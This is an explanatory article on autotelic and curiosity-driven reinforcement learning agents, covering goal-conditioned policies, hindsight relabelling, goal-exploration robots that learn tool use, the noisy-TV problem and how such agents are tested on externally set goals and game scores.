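# Agents that set their own goals, tested on goals set by others

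## What a self-directed agent is and how it is tested from outside

An autotelic agent is a learning system, usually a robot or a character in a simulated world, that makes up its own goals, tries to reach them and rewards itself when it does. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi first used it for people, such as painters and rock climbers, who absorb themselves in difficult activities without outside reward. Luc Steels had brought it into artificial intelligence by 2004, according to the online explainer *Goal Exploration Processes*. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its present meaning of an agent that learns to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals.

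Engineers usually train a machine for one job and start over for the next. An agent that has practised goals it set itself might already have learned much of what the next job requires. To find out, researchers have to give it a goal it did not choose.

### Rewards, policies and goals

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives *i* steps later is multiplied by γ^i, with γ a little below 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function, and the reward is called external. The agent never sees this function, only the reward for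 the step it has just taken.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), so that one agent can have many goals. The encoding z_g is a short list of numbers that identifies the current goal, and the policy takes it as input alongside the state. The function R_g measures how far the agent has achieved the goal, which provides the signal the agent learns from. A policy that takes a goal encoding as input is called a goal-conditioned policy. Earlier multi-goal systems often kept a separate policy for each goal, so designers had to know the number of goals beforehand, and practice on one goal did not help with the others.

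For example, suppose an agent starts in the corner of a ten-by-ten maze, at cell (1,1). One possible goal is to stand in cell (8,3). Then z_g is (8,3), and R_g is 1 if the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. In a maze without cells, R_g would be 1 whenever the agent was within some small distance of the target point.

The way goals are encoded (the goal representation) limits which goals the agent can set itself. If goals are encoded as coordinates, it can aim for any cell, but it can't aim to visit every dead end or stay away from the left-hand wall. Other designers have used images, block positions and sentences such as "find a red object or a wooden one", each of which also excludes some goals.

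### The training loop

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the maze it goes like this:

1. The goal sampler, the part of the agent that chooses what to practise, picks (8,3).
2. The policy takes (8,3) as its target and acts. It is still untrained, so it blunders down a side corridor and ends the episode at (2,6).
3. The agent stores every step in memory as a state, an action and the state that followed. It has not computed any reward yet.
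4. It draws a batch of old steps from memory and relabels some of them, replacing the goal (8,3) with a cell it did reach, such as (2,6).
5. It applies R_g to the relabelled steps. The step into (2,6), worthless a moment ago, now earns 1.
6. It updates the policy on these rewards, and then the goal sampler. Many samplers favour goals on which the agent's success has recently been changing, a quantity known as learning progress.

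Step 4 contributes a surprising amount to the agent's learning. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave the step its modern form and explained it with an example from ice hockey. A player shoots and misses to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Substituting the goal is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. In the maze, a move that took the agent from (2,5) to (2,6) would have done so whatever the agent's goal was. The substitution requires only an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from behaviour its current policy would not have produced.

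The simplest experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues shows how much relabelling helps. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target pattern. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task up to 50 bits. They argue that a bonus for visiting new states would not have helped the standard algorithm, because above 40 bits there are too many patterns (over a trillion) to explore.

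The experimenters supplied the goals in that work, so the 2017 agent was not autotelic. But relabelling suits autotelic agents unusually well. It requires recomputing the reward for a goal that nobody had set at the time, so the agent needs access to the reward function. An autotelic agent has that access because its reward function, R_g, is part of the agent.

Relabelling remains the default. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call it ubiquitous for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. They note that it assumes success is all-or-nothing and each state achieves exactly one goal. The maze meets both assumptions, but "fold the laundry" doesn't, because many states count as folded laundry and any of them may also satisfy other goals. Their alternative is a network that outputs an estimate for every goal at once,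 so the agent learns something about all of them from each step. On a set of 512 goals in the survival game Craftax, this ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, while relabelling every step with every goal was 264 times slower than the new method. The network did well on hard goals but sometimes badly on easy ones, and it worked best as a teacher for an ordinary goal-conditioned policy.

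### How much of the goal-setting belongs to the agent

Colas and colleagues call an agent "autotelic" if it learns which goal to pick next, which is less than the word suggests. Such an agent could also learn how to encode goals, which goals are possible and how to recognise success, but the label doesn't require these. The maze agent therefore qualifies, although a programmer gave it the coordinates, the size of the maze and the test for arrival.

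The label also depends on which components count as part of the agent. *Goal Exploration Processes* classes a system as externally motivated if the goal generator is in the simulator, but as autotelic if the same code is inside the agent. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a large-scale example, an agent for 3D virtual worlds that improves on automatically generated tasks. A task setter proposes a task, a reward model based on Google's Gemini scores the attempt, and the agent trains on the scored experience. Whether this agent sets its own goals depends on whether the task setter counts as part of it. The answer matters little for testing, since a test measures what the trained policy can do.

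### Rewarding knowledge and rewarding competence

An agent can also explore without any goals. Rewards that an agent computes from its own experience are called intrinsic rewards, and researchers sort them into two families. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) gives formulas for both.

Knowledge-based motivation pays the agent for what it encounters or finds out. Here *C* is just a scaling constant:

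- Novelty: r = C · (1 − P(e)), where P(e) is the agent's own estimate of how probable the event *e* was.
- Surprise: r = C · E, where E is the gap between what the agent predicted and what it then sensed.
- Information gain: r = C · (H_before − H_after), the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the world, measured as entropy.

Competence-based motivation rewards an agent according to how well it does on goals it has set itself. One version is r = C · (d_earlier − d_now), where *C* is a constant and *d* is how far the agent ended up from the goal, so the reward is high while the agent is improving quickly at that goal. The agent uses this reward to choose its goals, and a separate part of the agent, which controls movement, learns how to reach them.

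Seeking novelty and seeking competence can produce quite different behaviour. In the maze, a novelty-seeking agent heads for cells it has rarely seen, so it may visit the whole maze and still be unable to return to any particular cell on request. A competence-seeking agent keeps going back to (8,3) until it gets there reliably. Predicting something also differs from controlling it. If a gate in the maze opened and shut on a timer, an agent could learn to predict it perfectly but have no control over it. Oudeyer and Kaplan note more generally that the ability to predict a situation is sometimes only loosely related to the ability to change it.

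Only competence-based agents are strictly autotelic, because only they represent goals. But researchers also use knowledge-based rewards to help agents explore environments where external rewards are rare, and to gather data for a world model, a learned predictor of what follows each action. Agents driven only by curiosity face the same outside tests.

Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motive intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what those pieces mean. By this definition, a taste for surprises is intrinsic, but a search for food to keep the body going is not. "Intrinsic" also does not mean "internal". A child who does her homework to get the job she dreams of has a motive inside her own head, but they call it extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else.

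### Three tests from outside

An autotelic agent's success rate on its own goals is a poor measure of its ability, because the agent can choose easy ones. If it only ever aims for the adjacent cell, it will succeed every time. Colas and colleagues would ideally have people set goals for a trained agent to find out what it does well. As more objective substitutes, they suggest measuring how much of the environment it covers, how it does on goals withheld from training, and how fast it learns a later task. They add that later tasks are only a proxy, since self-directed practice isn't aimed at any particular task. Srivastava (2025), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning*, also treats evaluation as a distinct difficulty and proposes separate measures of exploration, generalization and robustness.

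Most outside tests take one of three forms, which differ in how much the agent may learn once a person has fixed the goal.

In a **zero-shot test**, the agent is not allowed to learn. The experimenter gives it a goal, such as the position (9,9), and counts how often it gets there. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) gives a strict definition that rules out fine-tuning, planning and substantial computation between receiving the task and acting on it. It acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, because some methods considered zero-shot search through their stored behaviours, and the search grows with the number of behaviours. Zero-shot use is also how people would most like to use such an agent. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) trains an autotelic agent on diverse goals in a complex system, then uses the trained goal-conditioned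 policy to produce patterns in that system on demand.

A high zero-shot score is strong evidence that the useful skill came from the earlier practice, but if the agent had already practised (9,9) a thousand times, the test shows recall and not generalization. A low score is harder to interpret. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) names three situations that goal-conditioned policies are ill-suited to: the agent has to discover what the goal is, there is no suitable way to encode it, or the encoding is too unlike those from training for the policy to interpret. Some zero-shot methods accept arbitrary reward functions and not just target states, which removes part of the problem. But *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) points out that the standard procedure gives these agents a set of states already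 labelled with rewards. If the reward depends on a user's reactions or on electricity prices, no such set exists in advance, and the agent has to find the reward itself, which zero-shot tests don't measure.

In **few-shot adaptation**, the agent gets several episodes and may use its memory of the earlier ones, but the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose a reward is hidden somewhere in the maze and the agent is told nothing about it. At first the agent can only search, but if it finds the reward in the fourth episode, it should go straight there in the fifth. Pappalardo allows 30 episodes, and reports how many goals the agent ever reaches separately from how well it scores as the episodes go by, because finding a goal once and returning to it reliably are different abilities. But the test favours agents built for it. A plain goal-conditioned policy with no memory across episodes will behave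 much the same in episode 30 as in episode 1, however many skills it has.

Bagot and colleagues suggest getting around this by keeping the policy fixed and searching over its goal inputs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, with unknown weights. After each step, the algorithm re-estimates the weights from the rewards received so far, then picks the input whose resulting behaviour best balances expected reward with visits to features whose weights are still uncertain. So far they have tested it only on a nine-by-nine grid, as a proof of concept.

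**Fine-tuning** is the most permissive of the three, because the agent's weights keep changing as it trains on the external reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for this test with twelve tasks for three simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a robot arm. An agent trains for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic rewards, then for 100,000 steps on the external reward of one task. The benchmark compares it with an agent that starts from random weights and gets the same 100,000 steps. Laskin and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it works for any kind of agent, whereas a zero-shot test of goals would have restricted the benchmark to goal-conditioned agents.

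Because the test is so general, a good result shows that pre-training gave the agent a head start, but not whether the head start consisted of useful skills, a better internal picture of the body, or weights that are easier to train. The random-weights agent also never got the 2 million free steps. The comparison is still fair if those steps use few resources, or if one round of practice serves many later tasks. For a single task, a better comparison would be an agent that had spent all 2.1 million steps on that task.

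The difficulty of any of these tests depends a lot on who picks the goals. Goals sampled from situations the agent has already reached would be much easier than the 51 hand-designed block structures in *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), which gives a simulated robot arm unlimited practice episodes. One structure is a T, with two blocks side by side on top of a third. It falls over when built the obvious way, but stands if the bottom block is turned by about 45 degrees, so that its longer diagonal supports both of the others. Ghugare and colleagues expect that an agent has almost no chance of coming across such a task in training unless it is given it. They also tested agents based on GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which failed most of the hard structures.

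Research on these agents addresses two questions. The first is how well exploration without an external reward serves goals that people specify later, and each of the three tests answers part of it. The second is whether such exploration amounts to a goal-independent information drive, meaning a tendency to seek information whatever the agent's final goal is, even when the information doesn't help. Intrinsic rewards of the kind Oudeyer and Kaplan describe can produce behaviour that looks like such a drive, because the agent receives them for gaining information regardless of its use. But when an agent seeks novelty because a programmer rewarded novelty, its behaviour is weak evidence that agents with other goals would do the same.

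## Robots that explore by choosing their own goals

Most of the countless movements a robot arm can make accomplish nothing or repeat the effect of an earlier one. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, therefore had their robots choose effects to aim for instead of movements to try. A robot that tries out movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, while one that aims for effects is more likely to learn to push it in ten directions, which is more useful if somebody later asks for one of them.

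This approach grew into a family of algorithms called intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEPs). Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) set out the general form in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, and Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) published a much larger study under the same title.

### A memory of behaviours

The simplest IMGEPs don't train a neural network at all. They keep a growing memory of pairs. Each pair holds the numbers that fix a movement, such as the course of each joint, and the outcome, meaning a few measurements of what happened. After some random movements to get started, the algorithm repeats five steps:

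1. Sample a goal, which is a point in the space of possible outcomes, such as "the ball ends up 20 cm to the right".
2. Find the stored behaviour whose outcome lay nearest to that goal.
3. Perturb it by adding a little random noise to its numbers.
4. Run the perturbed behaviour and measure the outcome.
5. Store the new pair, whether or not it came closer to the goal.

Suppose the best stored push moved the ball 12 cm to the right. A perturbed copy might move it 15 cm, which is progress, or it might clip the ball and send it 4 cm to the left. The second result doesn't help with the current goal, but it is now the best starting point for every goal on the left. Hindsight relabelling also learns from failures, but it does so by retraining a network, whereas here storing the outcome is enough.

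Even random goals push exploration outwards. A randomly chosen point is usually closest to an outcome at the edge of what the robot has achieved so far, so the algorithm keeps perturbing the behaviours that produced those edge outcomes. When a person supplies the goal, the robot looks up the nearest outcome it has achieved and repeats the behaviour that produced it, without the noise.

### Learning progress

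Some goals are already easy and others are impossible, so a robot that samples them evenly wastes much of its practice. Choosing the goals with the largest errors would be worse, because the robot would always choose impossible ones. The robot can avoid both problems by choosing goals based on learning progress, a measure of how fast its errors are changing.

Baranes and Oudeyer divide the goal space into regions and score each attempt by how close it came to its goal. They measure a region's interest as the absolute difference between the total scores of the older and newer halves of its most recent attempts, divided by the number of those attempts. In 70% of cases the robot picks a region with a probability that rises with its interest. In 20% it picks a goal anywhere in the space, and in 10% it picks one close to the worst attempt in an interesting region. Because the difference is absolute,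 a region also becomes interesting when the robot gets worse at reaching goals there, for instance after a joint breaks.

The 2022 version gives each object its own goal space. After an attempt, the robot compares its miss with the miss on the most similar earlier goal, and the reduction is its progress. It averages this over recent attempts in each goal space. One time in five it chooses a goal space at random. Otherwise, in the simulated experiments, the probability is proportional to average progress. Here is how that works out for three invented goal spaces:

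| Goal space | Earlier miss | Miss now | Learning progress | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand (mastered) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Moving a joystick (improving) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 79% |
| Moving a cat that wanders at random (impossible) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 7% |

The joystick accounts for 0.09 of the 0.10 total progress, so its chance is 0.8 × 0.9, plus a third of the 20% reserved for random choice. Once the robot stops improving with the joystick, it chooses the joystick less often and practises something else more. The random choices mean it still sometimes tries the cat, in case the cat turns out to be controllable. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) likewise justifies some randomness in the selection as a way for the robot to discover new activities worth practising. Forestier and colleagues used a gentler formula on the real robot, under which the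 three chances would be 31%, 62% and 7%.

### Reaching positions that the experimenter chose

Baranes and Oudeyer tested their method on goals the robot had not chosen. They let a simulated arm with 15 joints explore, then had it try to put its tip at 100 reachable positions they had selected independently. They compared four ways of exploring: goals chosen by learning progress, random goals, random movements, and movements chosen for progress in predicting their effects. When most of the goal space was within reach, both methods that chose goals beat both methods that chose movements, and learning progress beat random goals.

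The results depended heavily on the limits of the goal space. When the space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, only the agent that chose goals by learning progress still learned efficiently, because the random-goal agent spent most of its time trying to reach places it couldn't. When the space was 400 times larger, even the learning-progress agent did worse than one making random movements. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

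They also tried a simulated four-legged robot. Its gait depended on 24 numbers, and its goals were positions and orientations on the ground. The goal space was more than 25 times the size of the region the robot could reach. Choosing goals by learning progress again led to the smallest errors on 100 independent test goals, and its lead appeared after about 1,000 trials.

### Discovering tools

In the best-known IMGEP experiment, Forestier and colleagues placed a physical robot in front of a chain of tools. The robot, Poppy Torso, was a 3D-printed humanoid that could move only its left arm. It could reach two joysticks, of which only the right one worked. That joystick steered a small toy robot, which could knock a tennis ball around an arena. The ball switched on a light when it moved fast and set off a sound when it hit the edge.

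The experimenters supplied the goal spaces. A tracking system gave the robot the trajectories of 15 objects, and each object defined one space, in which a goal was a trajectory to produce. The robot could affect seven of the objects: its hand, the joysticks, the toy, the ball, the light and the sound. The other eight were distractors, such as an out-of-reach button and two robots that moved at random. The robot had to find out which objects it could control, and that it could use some of them to move others.

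Each run lasted 20,000 movements, and each condition had between 6 and 23 runs. In one control the arm moved at random, and in another the robot practised only ball goals, as an engineer might arrange if the ball were all that mattered. A third control followed a fixed curriculum from the hand to the sound and skipped the distractors. A fourth chose its goal space at random. The table gives the median percentage of possible positions or levels that each object reached:

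| Object | Random movements | Ball goals only | Fixed curriculum | Random goal space | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 26 | 18 | 22 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Toy robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The grid for the ball had 10,000 cells, so 1.1% is about 110 different positions.

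The robot that practised only ball goals never learned to move the ball. Until the ball has moved once, every stored behaviour has the same ball outcome, so searching for the nearest one can't separate useful movements from useless ones. The other robots learned to move the ball through intermediate steps. Random movements shifted the left joystick 2.9% of the time, practising with the left joystick shifted the right one 3.3% of the time, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy 23% of the time.

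The fixed curriculum did about as well as learning progress on most objects, though worse on the right joystick and the sound. In 2017, Forestier and colleagues reported that only robots without a hand-designed curriculum discovered the most complex skills, but they had only three runs of 5,000 movements for most conditions and one for random movements. The larger experiment supports only a more modest claim, that a robot can work out a good order of practice without an expert who already knows the chain of tools.

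Agents that chose goal spaces by learning progress also did better than agents that chose at random, but the advantage seems to come mostly from ignoring distractors. In a simulated version of the task, ten of the 15 objects were distractors that the agents could not control. Agents using learning progress moved a magnetic stick to 61% of its possible positions, compared with 36% for agents choosing at random. When Forestier and colleagues removed the distractors, both kinds of agent explored about equally well.

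These figures all measure how varied the robot's discoveries were. A third experiment, in the video game Minecraft, also tested whether agents could reach goals set by the experimenters. An agent had to avoid water holes, find a pickaxe, break through diamond blocks and push a cart along a track. After 40,000 practice episodes, the experimenters gave it 1,000 target positions for the cart and 800 for the pickaxe, though many of the pickaxe positions were physically impossible to reach. Agents that used learning progress to choose goal spaces had a median success rate of 11% on the cart and 45% on the pickaxe, compared with 9% and 40% for agents that chose at random. Only the pickaxe difference was statistically significant. Agents trained on the fixed curriculum scored 17% and 49%, not significantly better than those using learning progress. Agents that had practised only cart goals scored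 zero on the cart.

This zero-shot test shows that practising many self-chosen goals can prepare agents for an external goal better than practising that goal alone. But the external goals came from the same goal spaces the agents had practised in, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a different kind of goal.

### From self-set goals to an external reward

Many tasks are defined by a reward that adds up over time rather than by a position to reach. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, tested whether goal exploration helps with these tasks too. First, a simple IMGEP with randomly chosen goals explores for a fixed number of episodes, recording the external reward at every step but not using it to decide what to do. The recorded steps then go into the memory of DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, which trains a new network on the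 external reward. The test resembles fine-tuning, except that the second stage inherits data but no trained weights.

They compared this with DDPG on its own, which explores by adding noise to its actions or its network's weights. One task was Continuous Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration. A car that drives at full power for all 1,000 steps without reaching the top scores −100, compared with 0 for standing still. Until the agent first reaches the top, it can therefore learn from the reward only to accelerate less. Researchers call such a reward deceptive, because following it leads away from the solution.

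In 1,000 trials per method, goal exploration took an average of 3,875 steps to first reach the top. DDPG reached it within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials with noise on its actions, and 42% with noise on its weights. Exploring first helps because the reward doesn't affect behaviour until the memory contains some successes, from which the learner can learn that accelerating sometimes earns a reward of 100 points.

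However, the self-chosen goals contributed little to this result. Goal exploration usually reached the top during its first episodes, when it was still trying random policies and hadn't set any goals. Colas and colleagues observe that the problem is simple for an algorithm that the reward doesn't mislead. Goal exploration alone also performed better than goal exploration followed by DDPG.

The second task, Half-Cheetah, is harder. A two-legged simulated body has to run as fast as possible without wasting effort, and it receives a reward at every step. Colas and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 2 million steps. The goal-exploration data raised DDPG's average final score from 4,961 to 5,740 with noise on the weights, and from 3,596 to 4,521 with noise on the actions. Goal exploration alone scored only 2,105, because randomly perturbing behaviours is a poor way to perfect a gait. The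 data also made the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 1,288 to 573 with noise on the weights.

The goals do seem to matter here. When Colas and colleagues filled the memory with random policies instead, results became more consistent, but goal exploration still led to higher final scores. The scores are dated. DDPG with noise on its weights had recently led this benchmark, but a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, had already overtaken it when the paper came out.

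### How much of the task was already in the goal space

For Half-Cheetah, the designers defined a goal as an average speed and a minimum head height. The reward increases with speed, and a body that keeps its head up hasn't fallen over. For Mountain Car, the goals were the range of positions covered, the furthest position reached and the energy spent, while the reward depends on reaching a far position with little energy. The exploring agent ignored the reward, but its designers had given it goals that measure nearly the same things. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the goal space carries information about what is worth exploring, and they leave open what would happen if the agent learned its own goal space. Their results are good evidence that exploration helps when somebody already knows which features matter, but much weaker evidence about tasks nobody anticipated.

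The tool-use experiments gave the agents less help, since more than half of the goal spaces were useless and nothing marked the ball as special. But dividing the goal spaces by object was itself a large hint. Forestier and colleagues also tested agents with a single goal space containing all the measurements, so that one goal might require particular movements from all 15 objects. On the real robot, these agents explored almost nothing except the hand.

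That comparison changed two things, though. Agents with separate goal spaces also perturbed their behaviours more carefully, keeping each movement unchanged until the target object began to move and varying only what came after. An arm that had learned to grasp a stick would keep grasping it while trying new ways to swing it. In the simulated task, agents with separate goal spaces and ordinary perturbation reached 13% of the stick's positions, hardly more than the 11% reached with a single goal space. With careful perturbation, they reached about 61%. Most of the benefit of dividing the world into objects may therefore come from knowing when the right object has started to move, which again depends on the tracking system.

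*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in methods like these, an engineered signal or goal generator still defines what counts as progress. It instead studies what an already capable agent does when no reward or curriculum indicates which activities are worthwhile.

### Later work

One response has been to learn the goal space. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) did this using observations of another agent acting. Forestier and colleagues also describe two applications of IMGEPs outside robotics. One discovered varied behaviours in oil droplets by changing their chemical recipe, and the other found self-organised patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. The Lenia application learned its goal encoding as it explored.

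Another response is to replace the memory of behaviours with a single goal-conditioned network. A memory needs little computing power (the 20,000 movements of the tool-use robot needed only a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer), but it generalizes poorly when starting conditions vary a lot. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained one network on several kinds of goals, using hindsight relabelling and learning progress. Unlike a memory of stored behaviours, a network can forget old skills while it learns new ones. They therefore used the absolute value of learning progress, as Baranes and Oudeyer had, so that the agent returned to goals it was starting to forget. The method also worked despite distracting goals and changes to the robot's body.

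Robot researchers are still adapting these ideas. *tinyDSM* (2026) describes a tiny robot with very little computing power that selects skills by multiplying their scores for novelty, progress and difficulty. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), from the European project PILLAR Robots, cites 2025 studies on robots that generate their own sub-goals and on external guidance that influences what an open-ended learner pursues. Learning progress is also used outside robotics, in OMNI, which lets a language model choose the tasks worth learning, and in language models that write their own training problems.

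## Agents rewarded only for curiosity, judged by game scores and robot tasks

The results of the robot experiments depended partly on the goal space the designers chose. A purely curious agent has no goals, so it needs no goal space. It is rewarded only for encountering things it can't yet predict or has seldom seen. This makes it a good comparison for autotelic agents, since any success it has on people's tasks comes without practising goals.

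### Prediction error as the only reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and a few 3D simulations. At each step a network predicts what the agent will see after its action. The agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

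Here x_t is the current screen, a_t is the action, f is the prediction, and φ(x_{t+1}) is a condensed description of the next screen. The prediction network keeps training on what the agent sees, so familiar places soon give the agent little reward, and it moves on to places where predictions are still bad.

The choice of features φ matters a lot. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well. So did "inverse dynamics" features, which come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. Such a network tends to keep information about what the agent can control and discard the rest.

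Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, dying is just another transition, back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they could already predict the start.

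The researchers then checked the game scores, which the agents had never seen. In 75% of the Atari games, agents with inverse dynamics features outscored an agent that acted at random, and agents with random features did so in 70%. In Mario, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant developed something like walking. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually got so long that they broke the emulator.

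Random play is a weak baseline, though, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than that. In ordinary Pong, the agent kept the ball bouncing for as long as possible instead of trying to win points.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to high scores because designers guide players through a game by showing them new things as they make progress. In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so the curious agent keeps hitting bricks and collects points as a by-product. If this explanation is right, the scores reflect the games' design as much as the agent's curiosity, and a curious agent should do much worse on a task that nobody designed to be interesting.

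Curiosity can also help an agent find a reward that it would otherwise miss. In a maze of nine rooms, Burda and colleagues gave a reward only for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues then tested a well-known thought experiment, the noisy-TV problem, by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

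Suppose one pixel of the television is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. An unfamiliar corridor might start with an error of 0.4, but this falls to almost nothing after enough visits. At that point the television gives the agent more reward than anywhere else in the maze. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment gets a reward wherever outcomes are random, and the reward is largest where they are most random.

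Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can have the same effect as true randomness, because each can make something unpredictable to the agent.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the problem as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Prediction error rewards both. Their solution is to reward improvement instead:

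r = (expected log error before the model's last update) − (log error now)

The reward for watching the television is log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. For a corridor whose error has just dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, it is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.4. A separate network estimates the earlier error, because comparing single predictions would make the reward too noisy. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise and the model, the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. In their experiments, agents with this reward explored more of a 3D maze and got higher Atari scores than agents with the other intrinsic rewards tested.

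This is the learning progress that Baranes and Oudeyer used to choose goals, applied to predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in predictions in 1991, but Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a version that rewards improvement in cumulative prediction error, and tests it in a grid where half the cells display unpredictable images.

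Having a goal also makes an agent less distractible. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares a goal-conditioned agent with one that receives a bonus for novelty. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It visited 91% of the possible states, many of which differed only in the television's noise, while the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. Still, the television reduced their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% for the novelty-seeking agent and 8% for the goal-conditioned agent.

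### Curiosity, game scores and human play

Prediction error is only one way to define curiosity. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) asked which definitions correlate with high scores and which with human-like play. Because training a new agent for every definition would have been slow, they recorded seven agents throughout their training, over 2 billion steps in total, and then calculated how curious the agents had been by each definition.

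The games were Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the score. The other four each used one of two kinds of curiosity, with or without the score as an additional reward. The first kind, ICM, rewards errors in predicting inverse dynamics features, as in the experiments by Burda and colleagues. The second, RND (random network distillation), rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. These errors tend to be large on unfamiliar screens.

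To make counting possible, Matusch and colleagues shrank each frame to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades of grey. They then measured:

- **Input entropy**, H(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), where p(x) is the share of time the agent spent seeing image x. It is high if the agent saw many different images about equally often.
- **Information gain**, the reduction in uncertainty about which image follows each combination of image and action.
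- **Empowerment**, I(x′; a | x), the amount of information the agent's actions carry about the next image x′, given the current one. It is high if the agent varies its actions and they make a visible difference.

They defined human similarity as the number of distinct images seen by both the agent and human players, divided by the number seen by either. The correlations across all agents and games were:

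| Quantity | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain both correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than the score did. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better than scores for getting agents to play like people.

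Several things weaken this evidence. An agent that sees more images has more chances to match the human ones, so input entropy and human similarity are bound to be related to some extent. The agent that did nothing had the lowest value on every measure, which strengthens all the correlations. No agent's overlap with human players exceeded 3.5%, partly because each Atari game had only about 250,000 human frames, compared with 100 million per agent. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

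High input entropy doesn't necessarily mean interesting behaviour either. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, since moving the camera is enough to produce many different images.

For the question of external goals, the individual scores are more informative than the correlations. These are the average points per step over each agent's whole training:

| Game | Random | ICM only | RND only | Score only (PPO) | ICM and score | RND and score |
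|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 | 1.738 | 1.099 |
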